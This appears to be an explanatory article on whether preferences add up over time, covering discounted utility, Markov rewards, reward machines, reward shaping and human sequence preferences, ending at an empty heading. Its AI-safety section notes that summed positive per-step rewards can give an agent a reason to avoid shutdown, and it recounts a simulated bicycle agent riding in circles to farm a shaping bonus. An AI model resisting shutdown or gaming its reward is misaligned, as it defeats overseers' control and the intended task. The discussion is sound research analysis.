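# Additive Preferences over Time in AI Alignment Proposals

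## What does it mean for preferences to add up over time?

Preferences are additive over time when each period can be given its own score and the sum of the scores ranks whole courses of events. Economists have used such sums since the 1930s to model saving and spending. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions, aims to maximise the same kind of sum. AI safety researchers inherited this approach, and many of their proposals, whether for systems that accept shutdown or for systems that avoid side effects, begin with a reward for each time step and an agent that maximises the total. Adding up rewards is mathematically convenient, but it assumes something about what the agent or the people it works for care about, and that assumption can be false.

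### Agents, histories and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a robot or a program. At each step it faces a state, meaning a description of the present situation, and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The full sequence of states (or observations) and actions is a history, or trajectory. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has observed.

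In the most general version of the problem, each whole history has a numerical utility, and the agent prefers histories with higher utility. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent compares policies by expected utility, the average utility of the possible histories weighted by their probabilities. This version does not require rewards, which are numbers assigned to individual steps. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

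*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a survey of planning under uncertainty, gives the example of an office robot that fetches mail. The robot earns 10 points in any state where no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and loses 1 point for every action except staying put. In one six-state history, mail arrives, and the robot picks it up, walks to the office and hands it over. The robot earns 10 points in each of the first and last states and loses 1 point for each of four actions, so the total is 16.

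Boutilier and colleagues treat additivity over time as a further, restrictive assumption. Suppose the user wants no letter to lie in the mailroom for more than ten minutes. If the state records only whether mail is present, a letter that arrived two minutes ago looks the same as one that arrived twelve minutes ago, so no reward defined on that state can express the preference. Adding the waiting time to the state lets a sum of rewards express it, but requires many more states. This technique is called history augmentation, and the range of preferences it can capture depends on the axioms one accepts for reward in sequential decisions.

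### The discounted sum

The standard additive utility is

U(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = u(x₀) + γu(x₁) + γ²u(x₂) + … = Σ γᵗu(xₜ)

Here xₜ is what happens in period t, and u is the function that scores a single period. Each further period of delay multiplies the score by the discount factor γ, which is usually between 0 and 1. Economists often write γ as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is a discount rate. A rate of 5% a year makes γ about 0.95.

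The formula goes back to a short 1937 article by Paul Samuelson. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021), it was a by-product of Samuelson's attempt to measure utility on a scale where differences between levels mean something. Samuelson proposed observing how a person spreads a fixed amount of money over time and inferring the shape of u from the pattern. That inference works only if the person maximises a discounted total, an assumption that Samuelson called "completely arbitrary".

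Samuelson also disavowed any connection between this utility and welfare. The formula spread anyway. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) attributes the formula's success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, not to evidence. The economists Becker and Boyd similarly say that additive utility dominated research on economic growth and saving because it made the mathematics easier.

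In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of u. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines the return of a trajectory as Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ), where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The algorithms rely mainly on two value functions. V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a. Both count only rewards from s onwards, so what the agent did to reach s does not affect either value unless s itself contains a record of it.

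In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards and, when it is below 1, keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite. For example, with rewards of at most 10 and γ = 0.9, no history can total more than 100. Another interpretation, from Boutilier and colleagues, is that the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step, as when a robot may break down. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the agent becomes short-sighted as γ approaches 0.

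The discount factor γ can determine what the agent does, even though it looks like a technical convenience. *Separable Preferences*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the example of a tree that grows steadily. Felling it in year T yields one unit of utility a year for the next T years. The discounted payoff is γᵀ(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which is largest when γᵀ is close to one half. The best year to fell the tree is therefore year 7 if γ = 0.9 and year 69 if γ = 0.99.

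### Separability, additivity, stationarity and exponential discounting

The discounted sum packs together four properties that people often run together, and a preference can have some of them without the others.

Preferences are separable over time if how a person ranks outcomes in some periods does not depend on what happens in the others. Frederick and colleagues give the example that a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on having eaten Italian last night or expecting to eat it tomorrow. They add that neither Samuelson nor Tjalling Koopmans, the economist who later gave the formula its axioms, thought this realistic. Samuelson's counterexample was that drinking wine yesterday affects how much a person wants wine today.

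Additivity is a stronger condition than each period being separable on its own. It requires a score for each period such that the total scores reproduce the ranking. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* illustrates the difference with the function U(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂². For positive amounts, more is better in each period whatever happens in the other, so each period on its own is separable. But U(1, 1) = U(3, 0) = 3 and U(3, 2) = U(8, 1) = 17. If a sum of two scores, one for each period, gave the same ranking as U, adding those two equalities and cancelling the common terms would make (1, 2) and (8, 0) equally good, but U(1, 2) = 7 and U(8, 0) = 8.

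When at least three periods matter, separability can be enough for preferences to add up, as Gerard Debreu proved in 1960 in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. His result applies to preferences that rank every pair of histories, are transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C) and have no sudden jumps. A sum of per-period scores represents such preferences if and only if every group of periods is separable from the others. With three periods, this condition also covers trade-offs, so how much of Monday a person would give up for a better Tuesday must not depend on Wednesday. When there are only two periods, the only smaller groups are single periods, so one has to assume a cancellation rule like the one that Bergstrom's function breaks. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) adds a condition of this kind, the hexagon condition,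 for the same reason.

Terence Gorman, another economist, reduced the number of groups of periods that have to be checked for separability. If two overlapping groups are separable, say Monday with Tuesday and Tuesday with Wednesday, then the other groups formed from their parts are separable too, and the preferences can be written as a sum. The separability has to be strict, meaning that an improvement within a group always improves the whole. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where a weaker kind, in which an improvement within a group never makes the whole worse, is not enough.

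Whether a formula contains a plus sign is a poor guide to whether preferences are additive. The product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) ranks sure outcomes in the same order as the sum ln(1 + x₁) + ln(1 + x₂), so that ranking is additive. But the two formulas can rank gambles differently. Suppose the choice is between (1, 2) for certain and a coin flip between (0, 0) and (3, 3). The product gives the sure option 6 and the flip an average of 8.5, so it favors the flip. The sum gives them about 1.79 and 1.39, so it favors the sure option. An additive ranking of sure histories therefore does not guarantee an additive utility in the sense that matters for an agent acting under uncertainty.

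A preference is stationary if, whenever two histories begin with the same period, dropping that period and moving everything else one step earlier leaves the preference between them unchanged. In the example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, someone with stationary preferences who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow will also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. An additive preference can easily fail to be stationary. Suppose today, tomorrow and the day after have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.45. Ten units today are then worth more than fifteen tomorrow (10 against 7.5), but ten units tomorrow are worth less than fifteen the day after (5 against 6.75).

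Preferences can also be stationary without being additive. *Separable Preferences* describes a family of stationary preferences in which the discount factor depends on how well things are going now. The trade-off between today and tomorrow then varies with what comes later, so these preferences can't be written as a simple sum over time.

Exponential discounting uses the weights 1, γ, γ², and so on. It does not guarantee stationarity, because the score u may change over time. *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026) studies public institutions that commit to a schedule of discount rates while the people in charge, and their tastes, change.

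The four are tied together by a line of work that began with Koopmans (1960), whose *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* derived impatience from simple postulates about endless programmes of consumption. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) later fixed the technical faults in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*. Their version needs only two substantive conditions, which are stationarity and a trade-off between the first two periods that does not depend on anything after them. If the preference also satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, the first period matters, and the remote future does not outweigh everything else, then it must take the form Σ γᵗu(xₜ), with a single γ between 0 and 1. Anyone who rejects the sum has to reject at least one of these conditions, and the easiest to doubt is independence between periods.

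### A menu that no sum fits

Take a diner who eats fish or pasta on each of two days and likes variety. Let

U(fish, pasta) = U(pasta, fish) = 3
U(fish, fish) = U(pasta, pasta) = 1

If these preferences were additive, each dish would have a score a for the first day and a score b for the second, and a menu's value would be the sum of its two scores. The two varied menus would total a(fish) + b(pasta) + a(pasta) + b(fish) = 6, and the two repeated menus would total a(fish) + b(fish) + a(pasta) + b(pasta) = 2. Both totals add the same four numbers, so they can't differ, and no such scores exist.

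Rescaling the utilities cannot make this diner's preferences additive, because the ranking alone is inconsistent with a sum. Pasta must score higher than fish on day two if the diner ate fish on day one, but lower if the diner ate pasta. These preferences violate even the weakest form of separability, which Bergstrom's function satisfied.

Two easy changes to the description make the diner's preference additive without changing what the diner prefers. One is to record yesterday's dinner in the state and assign a value of 3 on the second day for a change and 1 for a repeat. The other is to count the two days as a single step, so the sum has only one term and fits trivially. Whether a preference is additive therefore depends on what counts as a state and what counts as a step, and in an AI system the designer chooses both.

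### Other ways to depart from the sum

The diner has a path-dependent preference, meaning that what the diner wants next depends on what came before. Promises work this way too, since whether it is good to hand over money on Friday depends on what someone agreed to on Monday.

Other preferences combine the periods differently. One could judge a history by its worst moment, so that three days scoring 5, 5 and 5 beat days scoring 9, 9 and 1, though the second set has the larger total. This rule is separable but not strictly so, because improving one day never makes the history worse but doesn't make it better while a worse day remains. The peak-end rule instead averages the most intense moment and the last, so scores of 9, 2 and 5 give 7, and the 2 has no effect. How far people actually judge this way is an empirical question. The discounted sum excludes both rules, along with any preference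 for a steady life over a turbulent one with the same discounted total.

A satisficing agent aims for an outcome that is good enough instead of the best available. Boutilier and colleagues describe planners that accept any plan whose chance of reaching the goal exceeds a set threshold. If "enough" means a total of 10 points, an extra 3 points today get an agent to the threshold if it would otherwise finish with 8, but make no difference if it would finish with 12 anyway. The value of a step therefore depends on the points earned at all the other steps, even though the agent is still adding up points.

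Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. Someone may have no preference between a career in music and one in law, and still have none after the law firm raises its offer slightly. If they had considered the two careers equally good, they would prefer law after the raise. Debreu's theorem and the axioms for discounted utility both assume completeness, and no single utility function, additive or otherwise, can represent incomplete preferences.

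### Where the sum enters AI safety

This section uses four terms from AI safety. Corrigibility means accepting shutdown and correction without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world more than a task requires. A reward model is a learned function that predicts how people would score an AI system's behaviour. Myopia means caring only about the current step or episode.

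Researchers often define methods for all four using per-step rewards, and adding those rewards together can introduce assumptions that nobody chose. A penalty that adds up small changes may miss a harm that appears only when the changes combine. If every step earns a positive reward, a longer run has a higher total reward, which can give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. A proof that an agent will behave safely when it maximises a discounted total may not apply to an agent whose preferences depend on how events fit together across the whole history.

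Three questions help locate the assumption in any proposal. May the reward depend on the past? Does it matter how the designer divides time into steps? Must the agent be able to compare every pair of histories?

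## Can any preference over histories be rewritten as a sum of rewards?

Any preference over finite histories can be rewritten as a sum of rewards if an expected utility represents the preference and the reward at each step may depend on everything that came before. This is often impossible with Markov rewards, which ignore the past and which reinforcement learning nearly always uses. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal captures all that people mean by goals and purposes. Several groups have since worked out which preferences make the hypothesis true.

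### From expected utility to a plain sum

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) begins with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms for choices between gambles. Completeness and transitivity are the same conditions as in Debreu's theorem, applied to gambles. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble into A and B, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks gambles by expected utility, and its utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

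For finite histories, these axioms give each history its own number but don't require the numbers of different histories to be related. Suppose a traveller takes either the coast road or the motorway from home to a town, then goes on to either a beach or a museum. When comparing single legs, the traveller prefers the coast road to the motorway and the beach to the museum. The four axioms still allow any ranking of the complete trips. For example, the traveller might prefer the beach after the coast road but the museum after the motorway, and would then need to remember which road they took to decide where to go from the town.

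Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's next condition, memorylessness, removes that possibility. A shared past may never change the ranking of two futures. Let t be a single transition (a state, an action and the next state), let τ be whatever follows it, and let t·τ be the two joined together. The utility must then have the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

where m(t) is positive and the empty history has a utility of zero. The proof is short. Under memorylessness, the agent ranks gambles that follow t exactly as it would rank them on their own. Two expected-utility scales that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The shift between the two scales is r(t) and the stretch is m(t).

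Because of the multiplier m(t), one trip can be better than another even though each of its legs has a lower reward. Suppose the coast road has a reward of 2 but leaves the traveller queasy, so later rewards are multiplied by 0.1. The motorway has a reward of 1 and leaves the traveller rested, so later rewards are multiplied by 3. The beach has a reward of 2 and the museum 1, so the traveller prefers the beach after either road. But the coast road and beach total 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.2, while the motorway and museum total 1 + 3 × 1 = 4.

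Additivity rules this out by forcing every m(t) to equal 1. Under the axiom, making the same change to the past in one branch of two gambles preserves their ranking. With a fair coin, "τ on heads, nothing on tails" and "nothing on heads, τ on tails" are the same gamble, so the agent is indifferent between them. The agent must remain indifferent when t is added before the heads branch of both. The first gamble is then worth half of r(t) + m(t)u(τ), and the second is worth half of r(t) + u(τ). If u(τ) is not zero, these values are equal only when m(t) = 1.

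Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's stricter version of additivity has no discount factor. A constant discount corresponds to m(t) = γ at every step, so a discounted sum is memoryless but not additive in their sense. They reintroduce discounting by giving the process a chance of ending at each step.

Under the last condition, path-obliviousness, only the start and end states of a history matter. The utility of a history is then φ(end) − φ(start), where φ assigns a number to each state. Chess and tennis fit this pattern because only the result counts, whereas gymnastics and diving don't. The traveller who likes the coast road violates path-obliviousness, since both roads lead from the same home to the same town.

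### One axiom that covers discounting

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found a single axiom that covers discounted and undiscounted sums alike. They also did without states. In their setting a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a transition t is one observation together with one action. The axiom, temporal γ-indifference, attaches a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 to each transition. For any two futures A and B, the agent must be indifferent between these gambles:

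- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

When γ(t) = 1, both gambles are fair coin flips. Let t be an hour in a queue, A a concert and B a visit to the dentist. Each gamble gives an even chance of the concert or the dentist, and they differ only in which of the two follows the queue. The chance of queueing is one half in both, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Someone whom the queue would put in a bad mood for the concert is not indifferent, so no undiscounted sum of Markov rewards can represent their preferences. When γ(t) = 0.5, the outcome that begins with t is twice as likely as the other, which exactly offsets the halved weight of whatever follows t.

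Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for some reward r on single transitions. To derive the formula, let B be the empty history, with utility zero. The indifference then reduces to u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), and u(t) serves as the reward.

Given the other four axioms, the new axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. The discount factor γ(t) is therefore part of the preference. A constant value below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a value of zero cuts off whatever follows, as at the end of an episode.

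### Why not just remember everything?

Bowling and colleagues themselves give the simplest argument that all this is unnecessary. Let h be the history so far and define the reward for the next transition as

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

If the reward at each step is the change in utility from adding that step to the history, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one. Any utility over finite histories can therefore be written as a sum of rewards. For the diner who wants variety over two days, the reward only needs to depend on today's dinner and yesterday's.

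This is a serious objection to treating additivity as a substantive assumption. If a richer state always turns a path-dependent goal into a sum, then the assumption is only about notation, and a safety method designed for sums should apply to any goal. Boutilier and colleagues point out that separability is a property of a particular representation. The algebra is correct, but using it can take too many resources to be practical.

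With 10 possible observations at each step, a 20-step run has 10²⁰ possible histories, even without counting actions. A computer looking up a billion histories per second would need about 3,000 years to get through them. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) leaves out history-based rewards partly because the number of cases grows so quickly with the length of the history.

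Learning can also take far more samples when the reward depends on the whole trajectory. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) study an agent that learns from a person who compares two batches of trajectories and picks the one with the higher average reward. They write that if the reward can be any function of the trajectory, finding the best policy may take on the order of Aᴴ samples, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. With 4 actions and 20 steps, that is about 1.1 trillion. The problem resembles a combination lock, where a wrong combination gives no hint about the right one. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that one policy is best from every state at every step, however the agent got there, which restores much of what memorylessness provides. The number of samples their algorithm needs then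 grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps.

Including a full record of the past in each state also means that no state ever recurs, because each one contains a longer history than the last. An algorithm that learns from repeated visits to a state will never visit one twice, and a test of whether the agent can return to an earlier state will always be negative. So a guarantee proved for the original states may fail, or become trivial, for the enlarged ones.

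The trick also works only for finite histories. For infinite ones, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh take the limit of the utility as the history grows, but that limit may not exist, so some policies may have no value to compare.

### Remembering only what matters

Few goals depend on every detail of the past. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) relies on this and uses a finite-state machine. The machine has a fixed number of internal conditions, or nodes, and moves between them as events occur. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) describes how a labelling function turns each transition in the environment into a set of high-level events, such as "picked up the mail". The events and the current node determine the next node, and each node has its own Markov reward function.

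*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) represents mail delivery with a machine that has only two nodes. The robot earns nothing at the first node. Picking up the mail moves the machine to the second, where reaching the office can earn a reward. The reward for reaching the office can therefore depend on whether the robot has already picked up the mail.

Order matters in many serious tasks, including two mentioned by Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant and the filing of legal documents. In their worked example, a treasure hunt, an agent that obtains a map, hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweller earns rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180 respectively. An agent that obtains the map but goes to the jeweller before the treasure earns 10, 0 and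 0.

Pairing each state of the environment with each node of the machine makes the reward depend only on the current pair, so ordinary planning and learning methods work again. Ten states and five nodes make 50 pairs, however long the run lasts. The agent doesn't need to be given the machine in advance. Rens and colleagues' agent infers one from sequences of observations and rewards, using an algorithm by the computer scientist Dana Angluin. It acts on its current guess and returns to learning when a reward doesn't match that guess.

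Reward machines can represent loops, sequences and conditions, but a machine with a fixed number of nodes can't count without limit. It can track whether a letter has waited for more than ten minutes, but not whether a robot has returned exactly as many tools as it borrowed if there is no limit on how many it can borrow. The labelling function also has to detect the right events. The machine can't reward a robot for keeping a promise if the function doesn't register that the robot made one.

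*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) keeps a reward for each step but changes how the rewards combine. Reinforcement learning algorithms can handle a discounted sum because it obeys a recursion, known as a Bellman equation, in which the total from now on equals the reward now plus γ times the total from the next step on. Other summaries have recursions too. For example, the maximum reward from now on is the larger of the reward now and the maximum reward later. The paper covers a discounted maximum and the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance that divides an average return by its variability, and tests the approach in discrete and continuous environments.

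Changing the summary does not always remove the need for memory. Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of its best moment and must choose between a sure 5 and a coin flip between 0 and 9. With no past moments to count, it should take the sure 5, since the flip averages 4.5. If it has already had a 5, it should take the flip, since the sure 5 adds nothing and the flip leaves it with a best moment of 5 or 9, an average of 7. The right choice depends on the past, but the agent needs to remember only one number, its best moment so far.

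### Goals that no Markov reward captures

How much a Markov reward can express depends on what counts as expressing a goal. If the goal is one particular policy that takes a fixed action in each state, a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other is enough, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out. But learners in complicated environments seldom find the exact best policy, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard that requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the flawed ones that training might produce.

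Abel and colleagues studied three kinds of goals: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies and a partial ranking of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes goals that cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, there are two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state, so two policies are acceptable. If both earn the highest possible return, then both actions are optimal in each state. The two policies that repeat the same action are then also optimal, although the designer wanted to exclude them.

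Failures like this also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward for any finite environment, or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. Adding memory often makes these goals expressible as Markov rewards. For example, a robot that records its first move can be rewarded for repeating it.

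Some of the impossible cases matter less. In one, two policies differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can favour one over the other. Bowling and colleagues reply that policies which produce identical histories should rank equally anyway.

Skalse and Abate examined three families of goals. In the first, there are several objectives, each with its own reward. They proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of policies only if it is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goals of ranking policies by their worst-served objective, giving one objective absolute priority, or maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

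Designers of safe systems like goals such as good performance with a cap on expected harm. Bowling and colleagues argue that such goals violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose expected safety must be at least 0. Plan A has performance 1 and safety 0, and plan B has performance 5 and safety −1. A is better under this goal because B breaks the limit. Now mix each plan half and half with a plan C that has performance 0 and safety 1. The mixture with A has performance 0.5 and safety 0.5, while the mixture with B has performance 2.5 and safety 0. Both meet the limit, so the mixture with B is better. The preference has reversed, which violates the independence axiom. The mathematics doesn't settle whether the goal is irrational or a sensible safety limit is a counterexample to independence. In either case, no expected utility over histories can represent the goal, so even a reward that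 can depend on the whole history can't express it.

The second family involves risk. A cautious agent might prefer a sure total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. The textbook model of caution applies a curve that flattens out, such as a square root or a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate proved that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories alike, the totals under one are just the totals under the other, shifted and stretched. The curve keeps the ranking but does more than shift and stretch the totals, so no other Markov reward with the same fixed discount can reproduce it.

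The answer again depends on what the designer may vary. Suppose rewards are never negative and a total of G has utility 1 − 2⁻ᴳ, a standard form of risk aversion. This utility satisfies memorylessness. A reward of 1 contributes 0.5 and halves the weight of everything after it, so two such rewards give 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which equals 1 − 2⁻². Bowling and colleagues' theorem therefore covers this utility, because it allows the discount to differ between transitions. With a fixed discount, the utility can't be rewritten as a sum of rewards. If the utility is instead the square root of G, the rewrite needs a memory of the running total.

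In the third family, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, the goal concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. In any one known environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but writing it down requires identifying every state from which the agent can return. No single ordinary reward works in all environments, unless the task was not really modal. Remembering the past does not help, because the same sequence of states and actions can be acceptable in a building with unlocked doors and unacceptable in one where the doors lock behind the robot.

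### Moving reward between steps

A preference over whole histories also doesn't specify when the agent receives its reward. Designers often add bonuses for progress so that a learner doesn't have to reach a distant goal by chance, but these bonuses can backfire. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that was supposed to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal but instead rode in circles, repeatedly collecting the same bonus.

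In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. Over an endless run with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs until only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every history from that state shifts by the same amount. Skalse and Abate note that the ranking of all policies, and not just the best one, stays the same. If a run can end, the potential of its final state must be zero, or else the bonuses may favour one ending over another.

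Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the undiscounted case using loops. If the bonuses around a loop added up to more than zero, an agent could keep gaining reward by going round it forever, as in the bicycle example. Bonuses based on potentials add up to zero around every loop. According to the slides, a general form of this condition is both necessary and sufficient, so no other bonus of this type is safe in every environment.

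An agent walks from A to B and then to a goal, with a reward of 0 for the first move and 10 for the second. With γ = 1, a potential of 6 at B and zero at the other two states changes these rewards to 6 and 4. Going back from B to A now gives a reward of −6, so a round trip between them adds nothing to the total. The total for reaching the goal is still 10, and an agent that maximises the total behaves as before, though one that looks only at the next reward may behave differently.

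The history-based reward u(h·t) − u(h) has the same structure, with the utility of the history so far as the potential. If the designer cares only about complete histories, they can assign any utilities to unfinished ones without changing the preference over complete histories. Setting them all to zero puts the whole reward at the last step, while other values can spread it across the steps.

### Three questions for any proposal

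These results supply three tests for a safety proposal stated in terms of rewards.

We can test whether a proposal still works when reward depends on the whole past by replacing the reward on single transitions with r(t; h) and rechecking the definitions and proofs. A method that needs only the total for each complete history will usually still work. A method that relies on the value V(s) of a state may need that state to include a record of the past. This is practical if the record is a reward machine with five nodes, but not if it has to distinguish 10²⁰ histories.

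Reward shaping can test whether an agent's behaviour depends on how the same total is split among steps. An agent that maximises the full expected total acts the same before and after shaping, but a rule that caps each reward, compares rewards at a single step or looks only a short way ahead may produce different behaviour. If it does, the designer needs a reason for choosing a particular split, because the preference over complete histories does not provide one.

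An ordinary reward function can't represent a preference that leaves some histories incomparable, because it gives every history a total and so compares them all. Bowling and colleagues point to a utility theory that Robert Aumann developed in 1962, which doesn't require every pair to be comparable. When Abel and colleagues start from a partial ranking and find a reward that fits it, the reward also ranks the pairs that the designer left open. More memory can't fix this, because the formula u(h·t) − u(h) requires a single utility function, which incomplete preferences lack.

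## Do human preferences add up over time?

Human preferences often don't add up over time. When people choose between sequences of events, many care about how the good parts are arranged, and when they look back on an episode, they give little weight to how long it lasted. A sum of per-period scores cannot reproduce either pattern. Some of these preferences look like considered views about how a life should go and others look like mistakes, so a designer can't simply copy what people choose.

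Much of the best-known evidence against discounted utility is compatible with adding up utility across periods. The 2002 review by Frederick and colleagues collected estimates of annual discount rates ranging from −6% to infinity. It also reports a survey by the economist Richard Thaler, in which the typical respondent would give up $15 now for $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years. Those answers imply annual rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Rates that fall with delay violate stationarity and can lead people to abandon their own plans, but an additive model can still reproduce them if each period has its own weight. To test whether the value of an outcome depends on what happens in other periods, researchers have to ask people about sequences of outcomes.

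### Choices between sequences

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates whether they preferred dinner at a fancy French restaurant or a local Greek one. Of the 82 who preferred the French, 80% wanted that dinner in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, a month apart, 57% put the French one last. A weighted sum would have to give more weight to the earlier date to match the first choice, but to the later date to match the second.

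The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home on most nights, so this version was almost the same as the question about a single French dinner, except that it drew attention to the sequence. Any utility function over histories, additive or not, ranks two histories the same way however someone describes them. A designer who wants to follow these students' preferences has to decide which description to trust.

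A preference for improvement can be consistent with additivity, because later periods may carry more weight. In a 1991 study by Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman, 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The preference seems weaker for plain payments. *Better is worse, worse is better* describes a classroom survey in which a large majority preferred 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 in 52 weeks to the reverse order. People can save early money and spend it later, so they may want improving experiences without choosing rising payments, though the same reasoning applies to salaries.

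The gap between events also affects the order people prefer. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. When the options were this weekend and next weekend, 90% put the aunt first. When they were this weekend and one 26 weeks away, only 52% did. When they were two adjacent weekends half a year away, 83% did. If every weekend had a larger weight than the one before it, the weekend 26 weeks away would have a larger weight than this one, so people should still put the aunt first.

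The clearest conflict with additivity comes from a wish to spread good events out. Another 51 visitors chose between two plans for five Saturday nights. Both plans had one French dinner, on either the first or the third Saturday, and meals at home on the other nights. The third Saturday was chosen by 88%. Loewenstein and Prelec then added a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday to both plans, and the share choosing the third Saturday fell to 49%, so at least 39% of the visitors must have switched. If their preferences were separable, a dinner common to both plans couldn't have affected their choice. But indifferent or inattentive people would also split about evenly, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

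A more systematic test by Loewenstein and Prelec supports the same conclusion. They had 57 visitors rate sequences of five weekends, each boring (0), moderately enjoyable (1) or very enjoyable (2). If preferences are additive, someone who prefers (1, 0, 0, 1, 2) to (2, 0, 0, 1, 1) should also prefer (1, 0, 2, 1, 2) to (2, 0, 2, 1, 1), since only the shared third weekend has changed. In 29 of 36 such comparisons, the rankings shifted in the direction expected if people like to spread out enjoyable weekends, including 13 of the 14 statistically significant shifts.

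Their model of these preferences adds two terms to the total:

Value = Σuₜ + βΣdₜ + σΣ|dₜ|

Here dₜ is the utility a person would have had by the end of period t if the total had arrived at a constant rate, minus the utility they have actually had by then. A positive β rewards saving the best for later, and a negative σ penalises bunching. If σ is zero, the formula is a weighted sum, so only the spreading term makes the model non-additive.

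With three weekends, β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2, a single treat worth 1 gives a value of 0.70 on the first weekend and 0.87 on the second, so the person waits. If there is already a treat worth 2 on the third weekend, the values become 2.9 and 2.8, and the person no longer waits. The model produces this reversal only if −σ is larger than β, meaning that the person cares more about spreading treats out than about improvement. In a study of 52 other visitors, the average estimates were β = 0.28 and σ = −0.13, which would not produce the reversal.

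It still fitted that study's ratings better than discounting did. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.38 for a discounted sum, which has one fewer parameter. The discounted sum's correlation fell to 0.08 when Loewenstein and Prelec ruled out discount factors above 1, as most economic models do.

All these choices were hypothetical, and Loewenstein and Prelec acknowledge that people who plan to save the best for last may fail to do so when the time comes. The answers also depend on the period people have in mind. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 visitors to imagine having coupons for two free dinners. Those with a two-year deadline typically planned to use them later than those with no deadline. A deadline removes options, so it should never make someone with settled preferences wait longer.

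### Judging an episode afterwards

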